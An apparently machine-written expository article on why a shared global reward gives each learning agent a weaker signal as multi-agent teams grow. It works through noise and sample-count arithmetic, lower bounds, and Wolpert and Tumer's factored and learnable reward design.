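# Dilution of a global reward as the number of learning agents grows

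## Learning from one reward shared by all agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. In its cooperative form, every agent learns from a single score for the whole group, called the global reward, team reward or shared reward. For example, each robot in a delivery fleet might receive the number of parcels that the whole fleet delivered in the past hour. This gives every robot the same goal. But the count combines the effects of all the robots, and each robot's own effect becomes harder to identify as the fleet grows.

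### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a number the designer has defined. It picks actions using its policy, a function that maps what it has observed so far to a probability for each available action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

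Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that its current policy does not favour. In a common scheme, the agent takes a random action with a small probability and the action it estimates to be best the rest of the time. In a group, each agent's exploration also changes the rewards that the others receive.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the standard learning methods into two families. Value-based methods learn a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation, or from an action in that situation. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for what comes next, and moves its old estimate for the action part of the way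 towards that sum.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters after each action a, taken after the history of observations h, by

learning rate × return × ∇ log π(a | h)

This expression leaves out a discounting factor. Its last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable, so a larger return produces a stronger update towards repeating that action. Averaged over many trials, these updates point in the direction in which the expected return rises, though any single update may be badly off.

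Subtracting a baseline from the return can steady the updates. Suppose that two actions bring returns of 100 and 102. Without a baseline, the agent reinforces whichever action it tries, almost equally strongly. With a baseline of 101, the returns become −1 and +1, and a single trial of either action pushes the policy the right way. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action, the average update stays the same and only the noise changes. A common baseline is a learned estimate of the value of the current situation. Actor-critic methods also train a critic, a value function that evaluates the policy during training, so that the agent can update before the episode ends.

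One central learner could in principle pick every agent's action, but the number of joint actions soon becomes too large. Two agents with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and ten such agents have more than 60 million. The alternative is to give each agent its own learner, which treats the other agents' effects as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) compares the two approaches on a small task in which two agents on an 11-by-11 grid must collect two items, one of which takes both agents to lift. Two separate Q-learners solved the task faster than a central one, though both approaches ended at the same optimal plan of 13 steps.

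The most common arrangement, centralized training for decentralized execution, lies between these extremes. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state of the environment and the actions of all agents, and may give all of it to a critic. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Many remedies for dilution need the extra information during training, and an agent that learns while deployed often lacks it.

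### Why designers give every agent the total

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe a design problem that starts with a world utility G, a function that rates the behaviour of the whole system over its whole history. Each agent learns to increase a private reward. The designer has to choose these private rewards so that agents that succeed in raising them also produce a high G. Unlike a regulator, who can only add to the incentives people already have, the designer of artificial agents sets all of their incentives.

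Rewarding each agent for its own results, though the obvious choice, can harm the group as a whole. Wolpert and Tumer's examples come mostly from economics and traffic. In Braess's paradox, opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey even though each driver takes the route that is quickest for them. In the tragedy of the commons, people acting out of greed deplete a resource that everyone needs.

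The game of Chicken shows the same conflict with two players. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or leave the road. Albrecht and colleagues give the individual payoffs, with driver 1's listed first, and each total is the sum of the two drivers' payoffs.

| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 stays | 0, 0 (total 0) | 7, 2 (total 9) |
| Driver 1 leaves | 2, 7 (total 9) | 6, 6 (total 12) |

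If G is the total of the two drivers' rewards, the best outcome is for both to leave, which gives 12. With individual rewards this outcome is not stable, because either driver can raise their own reward from 6 to 7 by staying while the other leaves. The game has three Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. All three give a total below 12. In two of them, one driver stays and the other leaves, and in the third, both choose at random and expect about 4.66 each.

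If both drivers instead receive the total as their reward, driver 1 gets 9 rather than 0 by leaving when driver 2 stays, and 12 rather than 9 by leaving when driver 2 leaves. Leaving is therefore better whatever the other driver does, and the same holds for driver 2. This turns a mixed-motive game, in which what raises one player's reward can lower another's, into a common-interest game, in which the players' rewards rise and fall together. The main argument for the global reward is that, in any game, no agent can gain at the group's expense if every agent's reward is G. The designer also needs to know very little about who did what, because the same reward is calculated once and broadcast to every agent.

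Agents that share a reward can still miss the best outcome. In the Stag Hunt, another game that Albrecht and colleagues use, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare; if they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter nothing. If each hunter instead receives the sum of both payoffs, the shared reward is 8 when both hunt stag, 4 when both hunt hare and 3 when they split. A pair that has settled on hare is still stuck, because a hunter who switches alone lowers the shared reward from 4 to 3. The shared reward does help at the start of learning, though. With a partner who picks at random, stag averages 2 and hare 2.5 under individual rewards, while stag averages 5.5 and hare 3.5 under the shared reward.

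A shared total is a less informative reward than an individual one. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that individual rewards are easier to learn from but create social dilemmas, while a single team reward is the same for the agent whose action earned it and for a teammate whose action was unhelpful.

### Divided incentives, noisy signals and moving targets

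Dilution of a global reward is different from the problem that arises in some groups when agents split a reward into ever smaller shares, although the word "dilution" suggests splitting. Suppose an action adds 10 to the group's total reward but carries a penalty of 3 for the agent that takes it. If five agents split the total equally, the agent gains 2 and loses 3, so it does better to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. Giving every agent the undivided total removes this problem, since the agent then gains 10 and loses 3.

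If agents bear no costs of their own, splitting the global reward G equally among N agents does not change how each agent ranks its actions. Each agent's updates become N times smaller, but the noise in them shrinks by the same factor as the signal, and a larger learning rate can restore their size. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) can therefore treat giving the full global reward to every agent as equivalent to dividing it equally.

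Splitting a reward among agents does harm when an agent's action also decides whether it gets a share. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports an experiment in which simulated agents chose which night of the week to attend a bar. When the agents divided the reward, results were very poor and got worse as learning went on. If only one night counted towards the global reward, it was in every agent's interest to pick that night, and the crowding shrank the reward they were dividing. Agents that each received the full global reward did reach the optimum, but slowly. They took 1,250 weeks of simulated time when one night counted and 6,500 when all seven did. With all seven nights, that was more than thirty times as long as agents with individually tailored rewards took. Free-riding and crowding don't explain this slowness, because the full global reward gave agents no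 incentive to do either.

That reason is noise. Suppose one of the delivery robots tries a new route and brings in two more parcels than usual, while two other robots, exploring in the same hour, bring in four fewer. The fleet's count falls by two, and the first robot's update makes the better route less likely. The robot still has the right incentive, because its two extra parcels make the reward two higher than it would otherwise have been, but it can't observe that difference. It observes only the fleet's count each hour, and in any given hour most of the change in that count may come from other robots. Over enough hours the other robots' ups and downs cancel and the robot learns to prefer the better route, but the noise makes this take longer.

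Wolpert and Tumer describe the consequences of an agent's own actions as signal and those of other agents' actions as noise, which, with enough agents, overwhelms the signal until the agent learns badly or not at all. This description still fits current systems. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of teams of language models, says that a shared reward gives each agent "every other agent's luck". In simulated drone networks, *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that the success rate under a shared reward dropped drastically on larger grids, and attributed this to each drone's contribution becoming unclear as drones were added. A larger grid may be harder for other reasons too, so the drop may not be due to noise alone. Individual rewards did better in the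 same tests, so they do not always set agents against each other.

The third difficulty is that the other agents are learning as well. An agent that ignores its teammates treats their behaviour as part of the environment, which changes whenever they update their policies. An action that was good earlier in training may be bad now because a teammate has stopped doing its part. Reinforcement learning researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It arises under individual rewards as much as under shared ones.

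Moving targets and noise usually occur together, but they are distinct problems. If all agents but one stop updating their policies, the target stops moving and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. But if the other agents still choose their actions partly at random, noise remains because the global reward fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the learner.

Amato recounts a result for policy gradient methods that Peshkin and colleagues published in 2000. If each agent follows the gradient of the shared return with respect to its own parameters, and all agents update at the same time on the same data, then together they follow the gradient of the joint objective and, under mild assumptions, converge to a local optimum. Each agent's updates therefore go in the right direction on average, even while all the agents are learning. The open issue is how many samples they need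 to estimate that direction well. Independent Q-learners have no comparable guarantee, and the conditions under which they converge at all remain an open question.

### Which agent, and which moment

Structural credit assignment, also known as multi-agent credit assignment, is the problem of working out which agent was responsible for a result. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with three agents that all choose the action "collect" in the same step. The agent on the left is too weak to collect its item, the two on the right combine their strength and collect theirs, and all three receive a reward of +1. A learner that sees only positions, actions and the +1 has no direct way to tell that the agent on the left contributed nothing and that the reward came from the other two acting together.

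Temporal credit assignment is the more familiar problem of identifying which of an agent's past actions led to a later reward. A lone agent learning a maze has only this problem. The drivers in Chicken move once and get their payoffs immediately, so they have only the structural problem. Most multi-agent tasks have both, and a method that traces a reward back to the right moment may still credit the wrong agent. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "structural" differently, to refer to credit among the parameters inside one neural network, and treats credit among agents as a separate topic.

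A global reward defines the agents' objective but leaves the structural problem entirely to their learning algorithms. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much one agent can learn about its own behaviour from a reward that every agent influences. The two-driver game is too small to show this.

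## Why the signal weakens as agents are added

Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1, and every agent receives the same reward G, the number of agents that chose 1. Choosing 1 is best for each agent whatever the others do, so the agents have no conflict of interest and don't need to coordinate. But they don't know this, and at the start each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent sees only its own choice and G, and has to work out from these which choice is better.

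### Counting the rounds

For any one agent, G is its own choice plus the sum of the other N − 1 choices. Switching its own choice changes G by exactly 1, which is the signal, and the other agents' choices are the noise. A random choice between 0 and 1 is always 1/2 away from its mean of 1/2, so its variance is 1/4. The variances of independent choices add, so the others' sum has a variance of (N − 1)/4 and a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/2.

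The agent can average this noise out by comparing its mean reward in the rounds where it chose 1 with its mean reward in the rounds where it chose 0. After T rounds it has about T/2 of each kind. Each mean then has a variance of (N − 1)/4 divided by T/2, or (N − 1)/(2T), and the difference between the two means has twice that, (N − 1)/T. The difference is 1 on average, with a standard error of √((N − 1)/T). For the gap to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

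2√((N − 1)/T) = 1, or T = 4(N − 1)

At that point it still has about a 2% chance of ranking its two actions the wrong way round.

| Agents (N) | Standard deviation of the others' sum | Rounds for a gap of two standard errors | Chance of a wrong ranking after 36 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 36 | 2% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 396 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 3,996 | 42% |

After 36 rounds, an agent in a group of ten almost certainly picks the right action, while an agent in a group of 1,000 does little better than chance.

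All the agents can learn from the same rounds, so the number of rounds does not have to be multiplied by N again. But with an error rate of about 2% per agent, about 23 of the 1,000 agents still prefer 0 after 3,996 rounds. If the designer wants all of them to be right, each needs a wider margin. A margin of four standard errors takes 16(N − 1) rounds, or 15,984, and leaves about a 3% chance that at least one agent is wrong.

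In the sum example, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2/√(N − 1). The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of that ratio, and so in proportion to N. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) approximate the variance of an agent's policy gradient as the agent's own noise plus N − 1 times the noise from one other agent, so the variance also grows linearly with N.

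### Rescaling the reward and exploring less

Designers often use the average instead of the sum. Like splitting the reward into equal shares, this scales signal and noise alike and leaves the number of rounds unchanged. In general, if an agent's choice moves the reward by g and the reward otherwise varies with variance V, the gap reaches two standard errors after

T = 16V/g²

rounds. Dividing the reward by N divides both V and g² by N², which cancels.

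Dividing the summed reward by the number of agents does matter if the reward also contains noise of a fixed size. Suppose the sensor that reports the reward has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 1,000 agents receive the sum, this error adds less than one round to the 3,996. If they receive the average, the signal is only 0.001, and the same error adds 160,000 rounds.

The noise also depends on how randomly the other agents behave. Suppose that, after some learning, each takes its preferred action most of the time and the other action with probability ε. Each then contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε), for a total of ε(1 − ε)(N − 1). This equals the earlier (N − 1)/4 at ε = 0.5 and falls to 0.09(N − 1) at ε = 0.1. In a group of 1,000 with ε = 0.1, an agent that still tries both of its own actions equally often would need 1,439 rounds instead of 3,996. Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues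 (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, similarly note that when an agent estimates G from its own action alone, the estimate is very noisy at first and becomes less so as the other agents' policies converge.

However, this saving disappears if the agent cuts its own exploration as well. It then tries its less favoured action in only εT of the T rounds, and the difference between its two means has variance

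V/(εT) + V/((1 − ε)T) = V/(ε(1 − ε)T)

Substituting V = ε(1 − ε)(N − 1) gives (N − 1)/T, the same as when every agent chose at random. If all the agents reduce their exploration together, the rewards vary less, but each agent gets proportionally less evidence about the action it rarely takes, so it still needs 4(N − 1) rounds.

HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, call the disturbance from other agents' experiments "exploratory action noise", and argue that gradually reducing exploration does not fully remove it. Exploration can also change what the agents learn. Colby and colleagues trained agents that acted at random 10% of the time, on a task in which the group does best when the sum of its actions is close to a target. They then froze the policies, replaced varying numbers of agents with random ones, and found that the group scored highest when about 10%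 of its members acted at random, because the agents had learned to compensate for each other's random actions. Agents can't learn to compensate in this way in the sum example, where 1 is the better choice no matter what the others do.

### Majority votes and all-or-nothing rewards

In the sum example the signal stays the same size and the noise grows. Other group rewards dilute the signal itself. Let G be 1 if more than half of the agents choose 1, and 0 otherwise. With 101 agents, one agent's choice affects G only when the other 100 split exactly 50 to 50. If they choose at random, the probability of this is

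C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to pick 50 agents out of 100. In the other 92% of rounds the agent gets the same reward whichever action it takes. The noise hardly depends on N, because G is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability and its variance is about 1/4. With g = 0.08, the formula gives about 630 rounds, compared with 400 for the sum. For larger groups the probability of being decisive falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the number of rounds again grows in proportion to N.

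Unlike in the sum example, the problem can get worse as the other agents become less random. If each of the other 100 agents chooses 1 with probability 0.6, the chance of an even split drops to about 0.01, and the learner needs more than 3,000 rounds. At 0.7, the chance is about 1 in 77,000. This does little harm if the group leans towards the right answer. But an even split is just as unlikely if the group leans towards the wrong one, and then hardly any agent will ever see its own choice make a difference.

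The signal fades much faster if G is 1 only when every agent chooses 1. An agent's choice then matters only if all N − 1 others have chosen 1, which has probability (1/2)^(N − 1). That is 1 in 512 for ten agents and 1 in 524,288 for twenty. The agents learn nothing until the first success, which takes 1,024 rounds on average for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. The difficulty is mostly at the start. If 100 agents each already choose 1 with probability 0.99, any one agent's choice determines G in 37% of rounds.

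Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used a case of this kind to motivate MADDPG, an algorithm that trains several agents using critics that see everyone's actions. In their proposition, N agents each choose once between two actions. Each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of choosing action 1, which starts at 0.5. The agents estimate the policy gradient from a single round, without a baseline. The estimate counts as pointing the right way if its inner product with the true gradient is positive, so a small enough step along it raises the expected reward. According to the proposition, the probability that the estimate points the right way is proportional to 0.5^N.

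The proposition and its proof use different rewards. In the proposition, the group receives a reward of 1 when all actions are equal, whether all 0 or all 1. When every agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5, the true gradient of the expected reward is zero, because slightly raising one agent's probability of choosing 1 makes a match on 1 more likely by exactly as much as it makes a match on 0 less likely. No gradient estimate can then have a positive inner product with the true gradient. In the appendix proof, the group receives a reward only when all agents choose 1. The result holds for that reward, and the probability of a positive inner product is exactly 0.5^N.

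In every round without a success, the reward is zero, so the update is also zero and the policies don't change. The result therefore doesn't mean that the gradient nearly always points the wrong way. Lowe and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial. They also point out that the variance of the estimated gradient falls as agents are added, but the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation also falls.

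In the sum example, by contrast, policy gradient learners do move, but often in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 101 agents and the baseline is 50.5, the average value of G. If the total is above the baseline, every agent reinforces its action, including those that chose 0. If it is below, every agent moves away from its action. Either way, an agent moves towards 1 only if it chose the same action as the majority, which happens 54% of the time. The other 46% of updates make the agent worse. This case still passes Lowe and colleagues' test in every round, because more agents move the right way than the wrong way. If all the agents used a single policy (parameter sharing), their updates would add up and most of the errors would cancel.

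### A lower bound for any learner

So far each agent has ignored what the others did, and a better-informed learner might need fewer rounds. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much better it can do. In their problem, each of N agents has two actions, one of which earns a local reward of 1 and the other 0. The right action may differ from agent to agent. The learner receives only the global reward, the average of the local rewards, and tries to find a joint policy whose expected reward is within some fixed margin, smaller than 0.05, of the best possible. For any such learner there is a problem of this form on which it needs at least

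(0.32N + log ¼)/log(N + 1)

trials, where a trial is one joint choice by all the agents.

The proof counts how many different outcomes the learner can observe. The global reward in one trial depends only on how many agents were right, so it can take N + 1 values. Over m trials there are at most (N + 1)^m possible sequences of rewards. A learner without randomness of its own always responds to the same sequence in the same way, so it can end up with at most (N + 1)^m different policies. Now choose each agent's right action by a coin toss. Any policy fixed in advance gets about half of the agents right, and the probability that it gets 90% or more right is at most e^(−0.32N). Even if the learner could end up with any of its (N + 1)^m policies, the chance that at least one of them is that good is no more than

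(N + 1)^m · e^(−0.32N)

If m is below the bound, this is less than 1/4, so the learner must fail on some assignment of correct actions. A similar averaging argument applies to learners that use random numbers.

With N agents, there are N yes-or-no facts to learn, and each trial can reveal at most log₂(N + 1) bits about them. For 1,000 agents, that is about 10 bits per trial.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, and say that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. Their formula gives a much lower minimum of about 2,780 days, or more than seven years, because "roughly linear" leaves out the constant 0.32 and the division by the logarithm. For 1,000 agents, the minimum is 47 trials. A central learner can always solve this problem in N + 1 trials by switching one agent at a time and watching whether the reward goes up or down, so the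 true requirement for 1,000 agents is between 47 and 1,001 trials. Agents that learn separately by averaging take several thousand. Knowing everyone's actions therefore reduces the number of trials, but can't make it independent of N.

The bound holds even if the learner can choose every agent's action, remember everything and compute for an unlimited time, and even if the rewards have no noise. No way of dividing credit among the agents can beat it if the global reward is the only source of information. But it is a worst-case bound, for problems in which one agent's right action reveals nothing about another's. If the designer knows that the same action is right for every agent, as in the sum example, two trials are enough for any N, one in which all agents choose 0 and one in which all choose 1.

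Extra information about the rewards also lifts the limit. If each agent in Bagnell and Ng's problem could see its own local reward, two trials would again be enough, since all the agents could test their two actions at the same time. Bagnell and Ng show that with local rewards, the number of trials needed grows only with log N, even when agents have changing states that depend on their neighbours' states. Their method estimates each agent's rewards and state changes from the same set of trials, then plans with the resulting model. The probability that any one estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of trials. A group ten times as large requires ten times as many estimates, but a fixed number of additional trials makes up for that.

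This result holds only if each agent has a limited number of neighbours, the learner knows who they are, and its exploration visits every local situation often enough. The global reward must also be an average of local rewards that the learner can observe, which rules out the majority vote. Planning with the finished model can take a lot of computation, which Bagnell and Ng accept because they consider it more important to limit real-world trials.

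Bagnell and Ng also compared the two kinds of reward on a simulated ring of computers, in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and the agents decide which machines to reboot. When the agents learned from the global reward using REINFORCE, the number of samples they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. When each agent learned only from rewards in its neighbourhood, that number stayed about the same as the ring grew to more than 100 agents. But they warn that REINFORCE with neighbourhood rewards is not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole group.

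## Two requirements on an agent's reward, factoredness and learnability

Neighbourhood rewards, like those in Bagnell and Ng's ring of computers, are easy to learn from but may not lead to the best policy for the whole group. The global reward matches the group's goal but is harder to learn from. From 1999, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a framework called Collective Intelligence, or COIN, for designing rewards that combine both strengths. Under COIN, an agent's private reward should be factored, meaning that a change in the agent's behaviour raises it exactly when that change raises G. It should also have high learnability, meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's.

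### A congested road

Suppose ten drivers each decide every morning whether to take a road or stay at home. A driver who stays at home gets a reward of 0. If x drivers take the road, each of them gets 10 − x, and the global reward G is the total, x(10 − x).

| Drivers on the road (x) | Payoff to each | G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

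If each driver's private reward is their own payoff, a driver gains by joining as long as fewer than nine others are on the road. The road fills up to nine users, who get 1 each, so G is 9. G is highest with five users, at 25. If drivers toss a coin every morning to decide whether to join, G averages 22.5, so the group does worse when drivers learn from their own payoffs than when they act at random.

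When m other drivers are on the road, a driver who joins gains 9 − m and lowers each of the others' payoffs by 1, so G changes by 9 − 2m. Joining therefore raises both the driver's payoff and G when there are up to four others, but raises the payoff and lowers G when there are five to eight.

If every driver's private reward is G instead, joining raises that reward only when four or fewer others are on the road, and the group settles at five drivers. But each driver's reward now depends on what all ten do. A driver who stays at home always has a payoff of 0, while G on those mornings can be anything from 0 to 25.

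### What makes a reward factored

Wolpert and Tumer define a factored system by comparing two histories that are identical up to some moment and then differ in what one agent does, along with whatever follows from that. Let z be one history and z′ the other. The system is factored if, for every agent i and every such pair,

sgn[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)]

where gᵢ is agent i's private reward and sgn is the sign of the difference: positive, negative or zero. Only the direction of the change has to match, not its size.

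The reward gᵢ = G is trivially factored, but so are many others. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a private reward is factored exactly when it is a function of G, the past and the other agents' behaviour at that moment, and increases with G. For example, the designer can subtract from G any amount that the agent's own action does not affect, which is the idea behind difference rewards.

In a factored system, an agent can still raise its own private reward and G while sharply lowering another agent's private reward. The definition of factoredness also doesn't constrain what happens when several agents change their behaviour at once.

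Wolpert and Tumer considered a different condition, that G must not fall when no agent's private reward falls. The road example with individual payoffs meets this condition because G is the sum of the payoffs, but the drivers still end up with a G of 9. This can happen because the condition only covers changes that leave nobody worse off, while each driver decides alone and ignores any reduction in the others' payoffs.

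In a factored system, an agent's best response to the other agents is also the action that gives the highest G while the others' actions stay fixed. If every agent plays its best response, the group is at a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can raise G by changing its action alone. Wolpert and Tumer called these equilibria local maxima of G. In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert describe them more precisely as critical points, because two or more agents may still raise G by changing their actions together.

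For example, suppose two agents choose numbers a and b between −1 and 1, and G = 3ab − a² − b². If both choose 0, G is 0, and either agent would lower it by changing alone. If both choose 1, G is 1. The equilibrium at 0 is fragile, because as soon as one agent tries a small positive number, the other's best response is positive too. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium where both hunters choose hare is more stable, because they can only leave it by switching together. Factored rewards remove conflicts between an agent and the group, but they don't solve this kind of coordination problem.

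### How to measure learnability

If agents choose numbers rather than options from a list, Wolpert and Tumer measure learnability as a ratio of two gradients:

λᵢ = ‖∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂z₋ᵢ‖

Learnability is the sensitivity of agent i's private reward to its own behaviour, zᵢ, divided by its sensitivity to the behaviour of all the other agents, z₋ᵢ. Suppose every agent receives the global reward G, which is the sum of N numbers, one chosen by each agent. The gradient of G with respect to an agent's own number is 1. The gradient with respect to the others' numbers has N − 1 entries of 1, so its length is √(N − 1). The learnability of the global reward is therefore 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.33 for 10 agents and 0.03 for 1,000. If each agent's private reward were its own number instead, the denominator would be zero and learnability would be infinite.

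A single value of λ means little, because it depends on the units the designer uses to measure the agent's behaviour. λ is useful for comparing two private rewards for the same agent in the same situation. It drops to zero where the agent is already doing the best it can, since the reward is flat there, so Wolpert and Tumer advise averaging it over situations where the agent could still improve.

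The same 1999 work gives a version of learnability that also works for agents choosing from a list of options. The numerator is the average absolute change in an agent's private reward when its own action is replaced at random and the other agents keep theirs. The denominator is the average change when the others' actions are replaced and the agent keeps its own.

*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a later paper by Tumer and Wolpert, defines learnability as the difference between the expected rewards of two actions divided by the square root of the reward's variance, averaged over the agent's actions. This is the signal-to-noise ratio from the earlier examples, so the number of rounds an agent needs is 16 divided by the square of its learnability.

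In the road example, suppose each of the nine other drivers joins with probability 0.8. Joining raises a driver's own payoff by 1.8 on average, and that payoff has a learnability of 2.1, so learning from it takes about four rounds. Joining lowers G by 5.4 on average, but G has a learnability of only 0.87, so learning from it takes about 21 rounds. A driver learns faster from their own payoff than from G, but learns to join a road that is already too full.

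If a city has 100 such roads with ten drivers each, and G is the total for the city, the learnability of G falls to about 0.08 and a driver needs about 2,800 rounds. The figures for the driver's own payoff stay the same. Tumer and Wolpert compare a global reward like G to stock options, which align employees' interests with the company's. They claim, without giving data, that options work better in small companies because employees of large ones can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

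Wolpert and Tumer at first only presumed that agents learn better from more learnable rewards. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari cite a proof that, with suitable scaling, a reward with higher learnability for every pair of actions leads to better expected choices. Learnability still leaves out much that affects learning, such as the quirks of a particular algorithm and the difficulty of searching a large policy space.

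Designers can also reduce the noise without changing the reward by letting agents observe more of what the others do. For example, a driver who knows how many cars are on the road each morning can account for much of the variation in G.

### Why an agent can't always have both

Ideally, a private reward would be factored and have infinite learnability, which means it would depend only on the agent's own behaviour. Tumer and Wolpert report that in general no system can achieve this for all its agents.

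Wolpert and Tumer use a two-agent example to show why a reward that depends only on an agent's own action may not be factored. The agents choose numbers a and b, and G = ab. Suppose the first agent's reward depends only on a and is higher at a = 2 than at a = 1. If b is 3, moving from 1 to 2 raises G from 3 to 6, so the reward and G both rise. If b is −3, the same move lowers G from −3 to −6, but the reward still rises. A reward that is lower at 2 than at 1 matches the change in G when b is −3 but not when b is 3, and a reward that is equal at both matches it in neither case.

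An agent's reward can be both factored and learnable if G ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. This is true when G is a sum of separate contributions, and each agent's own contribution is then a private reward that fully meets both requirements. In the road example, the ranking reverses once five other drivers have joined the road, so any factored reward has to depend on how many others are there. It doesn't have to depend on the other 99 roads, which produce most of the noise.

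### How the two requirements affect G

The framework connects the two requirements to G through a measure called intelligence. An agent's intelligence is the share of its possible actions that would have given it no higher reward, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In an example from *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002), 60% of an agent's alternatives would have been worse, so its intelligence is 0.6. An intelligence of 1 means the agent has played a best response. In a factored system, ranking an agent's actions by its private reward gives the same intelligence as ranking them by G.

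What Wolpert and Tumer call the central equation breaks the probability of reaching a given G into three parts:

P(G | s) = ∫∫ P(G | N_G, s) · P(N_G | N_g, s) · P(N_g | s) dN_g dN_G

Here s stands for the designer's choices, such as the private rewards. N_g lists every agent's intelligence according to its private reward, and N_G lists the same according to G. The last factor is the probability that agents do well by their own rewards, which learnability improves. The middle factor describes how well success by those rewards carries over to success by G, which depends on factoredness. The first factor describes how high G is when every agent is doing well by it, that is, whether the group has reached a good or a poor equilibrium. Neither requirement covers this first factor. Search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse state to escape a local maximum, address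 it.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the three parts on a small packing problem, in which 20 agents each placed one item and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. A more learnable reward helped far more than adding simulated annealing. After 200 steps, agents with the global reward used 7.8 bins on average, and simulated annealing without learning agents used 6.0. Agents with a difference reward, which is factored but more learnable than G, used 3.5. Adding annealing lowered this to 3.3, a change within the margin of error, and made no difference to agents with the global reward.

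### Scoring a reward before training

Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, measure the two properties by degree. To estimate factoredness, a designer samples situations, changes one agent's action in each, and counts how often the private reward and G move in the same direction. Factoredness is the share of comparisons for which

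[gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)] · [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0

The designer can estimate learnability from similar samples by dividing the average change the agent causes by the average change the others cause.

Neither estimate requires training any agents. Agogino and Tumer used the two measures to compare candidate rewards for simulated rovers whose movements did not always go as planned. In the harder of their two environments, which changed over time, this comparison was about 100 times faster than running full simulations. They still consider final performance the best indicator of a good reward. Later work, such as *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies the same two measures to deep learning.

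The strict inequality counts ties as disagreements. In the majority vote among 101 agents who choose at random, one agent's switch leaves G unchanged 92% of the time, so even G would have a factoredness of only 8%. For such tasks it makes sense to leave ties out. The measure also ignores the size of the change in G, so a disagreement that lowers G by 1,000 counts the same as one that lowers it by 1.

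The estimate of factoredness depends heavily on which situations the designer samples. For example, the factoredness of a driver's own payoff ranges from almost perfect to almost zero.

| Chance that each other driver joins | Average effect of joining on own payoff | Average effect of joining on G | Factoredness of own payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | +7.2 | +5.4 | 98% |
| 0.5 | +4.5 | 0 | 50% |
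| 0.8 | +1.8 | −5.4 | 2% |

Drivers who learn from individual payoffs fill the road, which creates the situations in which those payoffs mislead them. A designer who sampled only quiet mornings would wrongly conclude that the payoffs work well.

### When to accept a partly factored reward

Longer training averages out the noise in an agent's reward, but it doesn't correct a reward that favors actions that lower the global reward. Whether a less noisy but only partly factored reward is worth using therefore depends on how long the agents can train.

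Take the earlier example of 1,000 agents who each choose 0 or 1, with G as the sum. Suppose the designer gives each agent a noiseless private reward that favours the right action for 950 of them and the wrong one for the other 50. Once every agent has tried each action, 950 are right, and that number never improves. With the global reward, about 760 agents are right after 500 rounds, 950 after about 2,700 rounds, and more than 999 on average after 10,000 rounds. The partly factored private reward is therefore better only when training is short.

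The harm done by a wrong choice matters too. In the sum, each of the 50 misled agents lowers the group's reward by 1. On the road, a misled driver also slows down everyone else, and each additional driver who follows their own payoff does more harm than the one before.

Wolpert and Tumer recommend putting more weight on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they don't settle at a poor one. A designer could start with individual payoffs while few drivers are using the road, but would have to switch to a factored reward by the time there are five.

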